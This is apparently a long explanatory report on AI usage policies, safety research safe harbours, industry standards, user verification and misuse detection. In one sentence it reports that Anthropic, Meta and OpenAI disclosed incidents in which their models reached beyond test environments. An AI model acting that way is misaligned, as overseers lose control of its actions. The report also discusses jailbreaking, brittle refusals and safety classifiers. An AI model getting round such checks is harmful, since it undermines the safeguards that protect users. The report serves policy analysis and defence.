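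Much of the public argument was about whether a model can suffer. When Anthropic introduced the conversation-ending feature, it said it was "highly uncertain" about its models' moral status and presented the feature as a precaution with little downside. It also reported that Claude Opus 4 had shown "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. Critics thought Anthropic had gone too far. The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* mocked the idea, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) reported a backlash over user control and whether people should treat software like a person. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had written in September that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and that granting them moral protections would be a "recipe for disaster".

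Some of the reasons given for the rule do not depend on machines being conscious. Jackson Stakeman of Sparq, an AI services company, told AFP that these systems reflect what people put into them, and that this was reason enough for the change. TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* mentioned a theory that Anthropic wants better training data. SmarterArticles suggested that the rule might keep users from forming cruel habits, protecting both them and the people they later talk to.

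Each aim would justify a different rule. If the concern is training data, Anthropic could exclude abusive conversations without forbidding anything. If the concern is users' habits, a dark role-play might deserve as much attention as plain abuse. If the concern is protecting the model, the exemption for research would be harder to defend in full, since a research purpose would not make a painful experiment less painful. Anthropic has not said which aim should decide a borderline case, so a reviewer has little guidance.

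The vagueness causes limited harm while the usual penalty is a closed chat, because a user whom Claude misjudges can start another one. If Anthropic began closing accounts under this clause, it would need to define "sustained" and "needless" and move the exemptions into the policy.

### The free-expression objection

Vague rules also worry advocates of free expression, who often judge restrictions on speech by a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The test has three parts:

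- Legality: the rule must be public and precise enough for people to foresee what it forbids.
- Legitimacy: the restriction must serve a recognised aim, such as protecting other people's rights, national security or public health.
- Necessity: the restriction must be proportionate, and no milder measure would achieve the aim.

Anthropic forbids using its products to create or spread "false or misleading" information on medical, health or science issues. Protecting public health is a legitimate aim, but the legality of the wording is more doubtful, because "misleading" is open to dispute and the clause applies even where there is no intent to deceive and no harm. Read literally, it covers a patient who asks Claude to write up a mistaken theory about their own illness and shows it to nobody. A ban on spreading false health claims in order to deceive would be less restrictive and would still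 cover someone selling a fake cure.

The cruelty rule has a legitimate aim under the test if it protects other people, but protecting the model itself would be on the list of legitimate aims only if a model counted as someone with rights.

The main reply is that the Covenant binds states, not companies. A company may decline to help with a text, as a human ghostwriter may, and the user can still write it alone or try another provider. The United Nations' guiding principles on business ask companies to respect human rights, but they do not make Article 19 a contract term. Critics answer that a few companies now help very large numbers of people write, and that a block on drafting can stop an idea before anyone has read it. The policies in Klyman's survey give some support to both sides. They varied enough that a user refused by one provider could often use another, but most restricted misinformation,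 so there were fewer alternatives on that subject.

Providers can also argue that acting before harm is proven is necessary, because they see the request but rarely what the user does with the answer. If they wait for proof, they may never act. This argument is good for instructions that could kill people but much weaker for a disputed opinion about diet, and it does not excuse imprecise wording in either case. Anthropic's impersonation rule already exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, and a similar exception for private or exploratory writing would have few drawbacks.

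In its *Election safeguards update*, Anthropic reported working with three outside organisations, including The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a review of freedom of expression. The review concerns how the models behave, including in political conversations, so it may not cover the wording of the rules for users.

### A safe harbour for safety research

Rules against misuse can also deter people who are trying to find a model's faults. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (manipulating a model into producing output that its safeguards should prevent) without prior authorisation. The exception for security research applies only to the section on computer systems, so a university researcher who wants to test whether Claude can be made to write phishing emails must ask Anthropic first or risk losing their account.

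A safe harbour would be a company's written promise not to punish researchers who follow stated conditions. They might have to avoid harming real people, leave personal data alone, stop once the fault is clear, and give the company time to fix it before publishing. The promise would need to cover both account penalties and lawsuits, since a researcher who is safe from one may still fear the other.

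Supporters argue that requiring permission lets a company choose its own examiners. It can refuse someone whose earlier findings embarrassed it, or take months to reply. Independent researchers also test things that a company's staff may not think of, and publishing the results benefits users.

An obvious objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The cases of the extortionist and the contracted tester show that a conversation may reveal little about who is typing. Some tests are also dangerous in themselves, because a successful attempt to obtain instructions for a biological weapon produces the instructions. A company might add that publishing a jailbreak lets anyone use it.

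Careful conditions would address part of this problem. Researchers could register before they start, and protection could depend on what they did rather than on their claim to be researchers. The promise could exclude work on weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children, leaving it to researchers with specific approval. It could also require researchers to report their findings privately first. Some risk would remain, but the present rule also carries a risk because careful researchers will obey its requirement to ask permission while criminals ignore it.

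Even under a generous safe harbour, a provider can give up its own right to sue or close an account, but it cannot permit an attack on someone else's server or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences offer eligible users adjusted safeguards for certain work, which is different from a general promise not to penalise research on the model itself.

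### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A powerful customer may want an exception that the provider refuses. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides could not agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted a guarantee that the military would not put Claude into fully autonomous weapons or use it for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

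The two restrictions Anthropic asked for, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, were much narrower than its current public policy, which bars ordinary users from designing any weapon or tracking anyone without consent. But they were still ambiguous, because a drafter would have to say how much human involvement stops a weapon from being "fully" autonomous, and how many people the government must watch before surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance.

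The Pentagon's formula avoids those definitions by making the law the only limit. The argument for this is that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Objections are that the law may permit surveillance or weapons that a company considers dangerous, and that the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to judge what is lawful. TechTarget notes that providers generally accommodate governments that want AI for "any lawful purpose", including uses that would get a business customer banned.

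The dispute became public in February 2026, when President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic a danger to national security. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The designation does not stop them from using Claude for other customers. The Pentagon has since worked with other providers, including OpenAI.

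Anthropic went to court in California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government on one of them. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

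On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's authority. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

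The two rulings can both stand because they concern different legal grounds. The September decision left the Pentagon free to keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering its options, including further review.

Katsas's reasoning creates a difficulty for any provider that wants enforceable restrictions. To the customer, a provider that can enforce a limit by changing its model can also switch off a function in the middle of an operation. The parties could reduce the customer's fear of this by agreeing in advance who decides whether a use breaks the contract, how much notice the provider must give, and which functions keep running during a dispute.

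Anthropic's current policy still allows negotiated exceptions. The company may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm. Under a contract for all lawful purposes, Anthropic would have no such judgement to make.

The public can learn from the clause that exceptions may exist, but not which governments have them or what they allow. The clause also doesn't list any prohibitions that every tailored contract must keep. Anthropic could publish such a list without revealing any classified use, and a government would then know before signing which limits were not negotiable.

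## Industry standards and professional codes

A company's usage policy covers only its own products. Standards bodies, governments and professions write rules that apply across companies, but the penalties for breaking them vary widely. A lawyer who cites invented cases in a court filing can lose the right to practise, while a company that ignores the American government's draft guidance on misuse faces no penalty.

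The table compares the main rules. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) is the US government's standards agency. The White House Accord is a set of voluntary pledges that six AI companies signed in September 2026. The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) and the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) are large professional societies.

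| Rule | Whom it binds | Building or use of AI | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Both | An outside certification body | Loss of the certificate |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Both | Nobody | None directly |
| NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Nobody | Mainly building and release | Nobody | None |
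| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Building and release | The EU's AI Office | No separate fine, but compliance with the AI Act becomes harder to show |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Both | The AI Office and national authorities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| White House Accord | Six companies, morally | Building and release | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | None |
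| ACM and IEEE codes | Members | Both | The society's ethics committee | Up to expulsion |
| Lawyers' conduct rules | Licensed lawyers | Use | Courts and disciplinary bodies | Up to loss of the licence |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run its AI work. It requires a written policy, named people in charge, assessments of risk and impact, and regular internal audits. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation may leave out any of them if it justifies the omission in writing.

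The standard's controls cover matters such as defining a system's intended use, keeping logs, and giving staff a way to report concerns, but it does not list forbidden uses. If a consultant at a recruitment agency used the agency's screening model to guess which applicants were pregnant, an auditor would ask whether the agency had told staff what the model was for, whether its logs would reveal the query, and what a colleague who noticed was supposed to do. The standard binds the agency, so any punishment of the consultant is up to the agency or the law.

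Certification is optional. An outside body reviews the organisation's records and interviews its staff, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a check each year. An organisation that fails to correct serious faults can lose the certificate and any customer that requires one. The certificate shows that the organisation follows a process in the part of the business the audit covered, but not that a model will refuse to write malware.

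NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, covers similar topics but does not offer certification. It groups an organisation's risk management work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation might identify malicious use as one of many risks this way, but it decides for itself how much of that risk to tolerate.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its plans in March. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. If the final version leaves out misinformation, a company that takes its list of risks from the framework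 will have to add disinformation campaigns itself.

A voluntary framework can have legal consequences when a law refers to it. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. Following the profile remains voluntary, but a company that does not follow it may lose this defence.

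### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST addresses the deliberate use of AI to cause harm in a separate document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1. It is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent.

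Before release, a developer should work out who might misuse the model, for what task, and how harm would follow. The relevant risk is the danger the model adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. The developer then tests the model and its safeguards, and delays or limits the release if too much risk remains. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning after release.

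After release, the developer should use cheap automated scans to look for misuse and have people check the results. It should restrict users who misuse the model or try to bypass the safeguards, rehearse how it would respond to urgent cases, and share verified incidents with other developers. NIST warned that safeguards are often brittle, because a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it.

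The draft also recommends a safe harbour for good-faith researchers who follow the developer's published policy for disclosing flaws. Government testers already have similar protection. According to NIST's March 2026 update, agreements with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) waive terms of service so that testers can jailbreak models.

AI 800-1 appears to have stalled as a draft. NIST published the second version in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page gave 15 March 2025 as the deadline for further comments. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*, an entry in a database of technology rules, still listed the draft's status as "processing consultation" after that deadline. The March 2026 update listed three later documents in the series, AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4, but not AI 800-1. It also announced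 guidance on preventing distillation.

The political basis for the draft has also weakened. NIST wrote it partly to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in the same month the second version came out. Developers can still use the draft's advice, much of which is sensible under any government. But the draft has not become a finished standard, so customers cannot ask developers for proof that they comply with one.

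### The European Union's Code and Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. It bans some practices, both for companies that sell AI systems and for businesses that use them. For example, an insurer may not run a chatbot that exploits elderly customers' confusion and causes them serious financial harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The Act's duties on deployers do not apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes.

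Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in schools and courts, will also have to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The EU has delayed these duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Separate duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Providers must document their models, including the usage policies that apply to them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attack, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

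The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. The dangers it names include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider must assess whether its model makes them more likely, and can respond by filtering requests or limiting some functions to vetted users. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office by deadlines that depend on the harm. If the model was involved in a death, the first report is due within ten days.

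Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. When it came out, Meta declined to sign and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the EU AI Act and show by other means that it does. A signatory that breaks the Code pays no fine for that alone, although the same failure may breach the Act.

The difference between the two texts is particularly clear for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so its fullest set of duties may not apply to them.

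If a thief directs an AI agent to empty people's bank accounts, one company may have trained the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the payment tool it used. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that requiring providers to pass information down the supply chain does not solve it. Enforcement is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities, which may slow a response. The researchers were also concerned that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the rules.

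The Act and the Code mostly govern the companies that made the tools, and can require them to make theft harder. A prosecutor would charge the thief under ordinary criminal law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four "layers":

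- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This second requirement addresses a different problem from human misuse. Mascellino reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their own models reached beyond test environments.

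The Accord therefore governs how models are built and released. A company that monitors a model's knowledge of chemistry may learn what a malicious user could do with the model, but the four layers do not require the company to identify such a user, close their account or call the police.

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

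- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The word "aim" makes the board meeting a weaker promise than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported the same wording. Stan also pointed out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and still have no findings a year later.

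Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both descriptions are fair, since the companies publicly accepted responsibility but nobody else gained the power to enforce it. The text does not rule out later laws.

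The outside auditors could supply some of the missing pressure if they are independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could choose a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a narrow scope that excludes the worst risks. Customers might then read a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

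Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. This shows why disclosure rules are needed, since firms with relevant experience may already have the companies they assess as clients, but it does not make Schellman unfit to assess Anthropic again. Desai's proposed remedies are much the same as what professions require of their members. They include minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' own work.

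### What the ACM and IEEE can do to a member

Unlike the Accord, professional codes bind individuals. The ACM's Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, last revised in 2018, directs members to avoid harm and to access computer systems only with authorisation or for a compelling public good. It calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. The IEEE's code, revised in 2020, directs members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first and to avoid injuring others through malicious acts.

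The ACM and IEEE codes of ethics cover both building technology and using it. A member who designs a voice-cloning program for fraudsters, or uses one to steal from a relative, violates them. Anyone can file a complaint with the relevant society, which may investigate. The ACM's strongest penalty is expulsion, and the IEEE can censure, suspend or expel members.

Expulsion may embarrass an engineer and exclude them from some conferences and committees. But most programmers do not need to belong to either society to work, so an expelled member can keep the same job. Programmers who never joined cannot be expelled at all.

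### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have more to lose because in most countries they need a licence to represent other people in court, and the body that grants it can take it away.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, sets out how lawyers' duties apply to AI. Lawyers must understand an AI tool well enough to use it competently and check its output to the degree the task requires. They must supervise colleagues who use it, and they need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that may learn from it and reveal it to others. They can't bill for hours the tool has saved. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form, and those state rules are binding.

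A lawyer who signs a court document takes responsibility for it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law before filing. A language model can produce a case name, a docket number and a persuasive quotation for a judgment that does not exist. Because the duty to check predates language models, courts did not need a new rule to punish lawyers who filed these fabricated citations.

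| Case | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Lawyers cited invented cases from ChatGPT and stood by them when the court asked questions | $5,000 fine, and letters to the judges falsely named as authors |
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | A lawyer filed invented cases, then falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |
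| *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* (England, 2025) | Lawyers in two separate cases relied on authorities that did not exist | Referral to professional regulators |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | A lawyer added unchecked ChatGPT citations to two motions, and colleagues signed them | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) | 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were fabricated | $10,000 fine and notice to the state bar |

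These cases are a small sample. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions involving material invented by AI. The database held a few hundred decisions in mid-2025 and more than 1,000 by the spring of 2026. Financial penalties have also grown. In a dispute over an Oregon winery, penalties and the other side's legal costs came to about $110,000.

Most of these cases involve carelessness rather than malice. The typical lawyer believed the citations were real and failed to look them up, which has little in common with using AI to defraud someone. The mistake still harms people, because opponents pay to search for cases that do not exist and clients may lose good arguments.

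Punishment tends to be heavier when dishonesty follows the mistake. In *Mata*, the judge found bad faith partly because the lawyers kept defending the cited cases after others could not find them. In *Crabill*, the lawyer's lie about an intern made the case much worse. In *Ayinde*, the English High Court listed responses ranging from a public warning and an order for costs to referral to a regulator and proceedings for contempt. It reserved referral to the police for the most serious conduct, such as deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice.

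It is less clear whether the penalties deter anyone. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* thought the number of incidents showed that fines and embarrassment had failed, and chose penalties that would reach the lawyers' other clients and courts. The growing count only partly supports that view, because lawyers were also using AI more, and judges and opponents had learned to look for invented cases. Without knowing how many AI-assisted filings were sound, nobody can tell from the database whether lawyers became more or less careful.

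### What a professional standard would need

The discipline of lawyers works through several parts that the ACM and IEEE codes have only in some measure. A professional standard for AI use would need all of them:

1. A register or licence: the profession must know who its members are, and removal must cost them something they need.
2. A written duty: members must know beforehand what they have to do and what they must not do.
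3. A complaints body: clients, colleagues and strangers must have somewhere to report a breach, with staff who can demand records.
4. A hearing: the accused member must see the evidence and answer it before people who did not bring the complaint, with a right of appeal.
5. Graded penalties: the body needs choices between a warning and permanent removal.
6. Publication: employers and clients must be able to find out what the body decided.

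Suppose a country licensed security testers and wrote this duty for them: "A tester must confirm the owner's permission before directing an AI system at any network, and must stop when the permission ends." One tester mistypes an address and probes a stranger's server, but stops and reports the mistake. Another keeps testing systems the client excluded, because the results are interesting. A third copies customer records and sells them.

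All three broke the duty. The panel might give the first a warning and require extra training, suspend the second for six months, and permanently remove the third and pass the evidence to the police. It could ask each for contracts and logs that no AI provider would see. This gives it an advantage over a company enforcing its own rules, which has to infer permission and motive largely from what the user typed.

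Removing any one part would weaken the others. Without a written duty, the tester who went beyond the contract could argue that nobody had defined its limits. Without publication, the tester who sold the records could move to another city and find new clients. And if testers did not need a licence to work, all three could ignore the panel, as an expelled ACM member can ignore the ACM. Britain's chartered register for cyber security specialists has this weakness because people can work in the field without joining it.

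Professional bodies also have failings. Members may judge colleagues leniently, complaints can take years to resolve, and licensing can keep out capable people who cannot afford the training. Lay members on disciplinary panels, modest fees and public reasons for each decision would reduce these problems, though they would slow the process somewhat and cost money.

### People outside any profession

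One objection is that anyone can use AI. A fraudster needs no qualification to write a phishing email with a chatbot, and will not seek one. Many of the people in Charlotin's database represented themselves, so they had no professional licence to lose, although a judge could still fine them or dismiss their claims.

A government could respond by licensing every user. That would burden a student who wants help with an essay, while a criminal could evade the rule by borrowing an account or running an open-weight model at home. It would also require official permission to use a general writing tool, which raises a more serious free-expression problem than any company's policy does.

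A more practical approach is to license certain acts, whatever tool a person uses. The law already bars unqualified people from performing surgery or representing others in court. A profession can then attach duties about AI use to the work that only its members may do. Under such a rule, lawyers must check a model's answer before passing it to a client, but non-lawyers can still ask a model about a legal problem.

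Some work with AI could join that list. Outside auditors are better candidates than ordinary users because there are few of them, the public relies on their reports, and a company that must hire one by a deadline may prefer one who is easy to please. Financial auditing offers a precedent. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States required firms that audit public companies to register with a board that can inspect them, fine them and bar them from the work. A similar register for AI auditors would give the Accord's third layer a definition of "independent" and a penalty for falsely claiming independence.

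Professional standards can help against fraudsters only indirectly. Providers could ask for proof of registration before relaxing safeguards on dangerous work, so an outsider would have to steal or forge a credential to get the same help. A registered tester could still turn to crime, but would have given their name, accepted a written duty and put their livelihood at risk.

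## Verifying users and detecting violations

AI providers know much less about most of their users than a professional body knows about its members. Someone who opens a free account usually gives an email address and sometimes a phone number. A subscriber adds a payment card, and a business adds a company name and billing contact. The provider can use these details to tell that two accounts share a card, but can learn little from them about what either account holder intends to do.

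Providers also restrict access by location. Anthropic lists supported regions and forbids customers from giving access to anyone outside them. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the Russian operators whose accounts it closed in August and October 2026 had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The limits also shut out honest residents of the excluded countries.

Age limits rely mostly on trust. Anthropic requires users of its own apps to be at least 18, while OpenAI allows teenagers aged 13 and over with a parent's permission. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as what time of day an account is active and how long it has existed. If the system mistakes an adult for a minor, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers until the adult proves their age, for instance with a selfie. Most adults avoid an identity check this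 way, but the system has to analyse everyone's behaviour.

### Verification programmes for security work

Verification programmes relax safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. They are meant to distinguish a contracted security tester from an extortionist, whose requests may look the same. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. Users do not need to be in any tier for ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code or patching known flaws.

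| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a suspected flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers attack systems to find weaknesses | Authorised attacks and the development of tools for them | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
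| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm must also show a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can instead show a year's registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

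Applicants must also protect their accounts, because anyone who stole one would get the relaxed safeguards too. The two higher tiers require background checks, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing.

Approved users must still follow the usage policy. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden in every tier. In a letter to one member, Anthropic (2026) also ruled out ransomware development and explained how to report a block that seemed mistaken. The programme does not change safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

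Of the people who wanted to find a flaw in a login page, the student and the bug hunter could apply for Defense Access as individuals, but neither could get the tier for developing attacks. The contracted tester's firm could apply for Red Team Access but would need separate approval to use it for clients. Even a verified bug hunter would have no right to test a payroll system that its owner had excluded from testing. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. That confirmation covers future tests in general, not any particular one.

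OpenAI's equivalent for individuals is Trusted Access for Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that applicants go through a government ID check and bank-style "know your customer" screening. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the scheme covers work such as malware analysis and checking flaws and patches, with tighter restrictions on high-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

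Individual members also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one logging in. Both trade publications gave 1 September as the deadline, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives existing members until 1 October. Anyone who misses the deadline keeps access to ChatGPT with its standard safeguards.

Organisations apply through a separate OpenAI form, *Request Daybreak Access*, and describe their professional use. OpenAI says on the form that it does not expect the checks to stop all misuse.

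### Access for biology and medicine

Biology raises the same difficulty as security work, because a method for studying how a virus spreads may also help someone make it spread faster. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program as well as one for security. OpenAI has separate routes for its general models and for a specialised one.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its general models for legitimate biological work. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do. OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for organisations that work to improve human health, conduct legitimate research and have strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The model started as a preview for selected business customers in April. Eligible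 organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

These routes favour institutions because a university laboratory has a biosafety officer who can answer OpenAI's questions, while a retired virologist working alone does not. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions with service agreements, acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The case for accepting that friction is stronger in biology than in most fields, because a single mistaken approval could contribute to an epidemic.

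### What verification costs honest users

Members of Anthropic's security programme give up some privacy. Anthropic normally stores their conversations to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt from storage, and it requires that people be able to review what its automated systems flag. Storage can also put clients at risk, since a tester's conversations may describe a client's unrepaired flaws, and a thief who obtained the copies would have a list of targets. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

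Some applicants cannot qualify however careful they are. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to hand over access. Anthropic might therefore refuse a hospital's security team because the hospital's government could demand access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. People who publish security research under a pseudonym have to give the company their legal name if they want to qualify.

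Verification can also go wrong. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check, run by an outside company called Persona, but still being told that the account was unverified or ineligible. Anthropic had admitted the same person immediately. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they had no way to escalate the case. One complaint is not enough to establish how common such failures are, but honest applicants have no way to correct the problem if they are refused without a reason or a review. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days.

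### From one message to a linked network

Most users never apply for special access, so providers rely on monitoring how they use the product. Detection generally starts with a classifier that scores a request, the model's answer or both. The provider chooses the score at which the system blocks the answer or flags the conversation. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more innocent people.

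In early 2025, Anthropic published results for classifiers it had trained to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Even an effective classifier can therefore block many harmless requests when millions of people use the product.

A single message is often not enough evidence of a violation. Suppose an extortionist asks Claude about a flaw in a login page. Over the next two weeks, the same account asks about the login pages of three unrelated companies and then how to sort customer records by value. A security tester with several clients might ask about the login pages, but the question about customer records fits theft better. The provider can see this pattern only if it compares conversations over time, which is a practical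 reason for storing them.

A human reviewer can then read the flagged material in context. The reviewer might find a contract that explains the questions, or a message about selling the records. Reviewers also have to judge whether a user poses a threat offline, as OpenAI's staff did with the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Reading private conversations is intrusive, so a provider should limit who may do it and how much they see.

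If the reviewer suspects an organised operation, investigators look for related accounts. They might find that another account with the same payment card asked for help with a ransom note. A shared card is not proof, because families and colleagues share cards, but similar requests made at similar times would strengthen the case. Investigators can also compare the accounts' output with material on public websites.

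A provider still sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption. Its operators used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models, so OpenAI could see the prompts but would have to find the videos elsewhere.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier's flags are mostly false positives when malicious users are rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Human reviewers then confirm 90% of the correct flags and, by mistake, 1% of the false ones.

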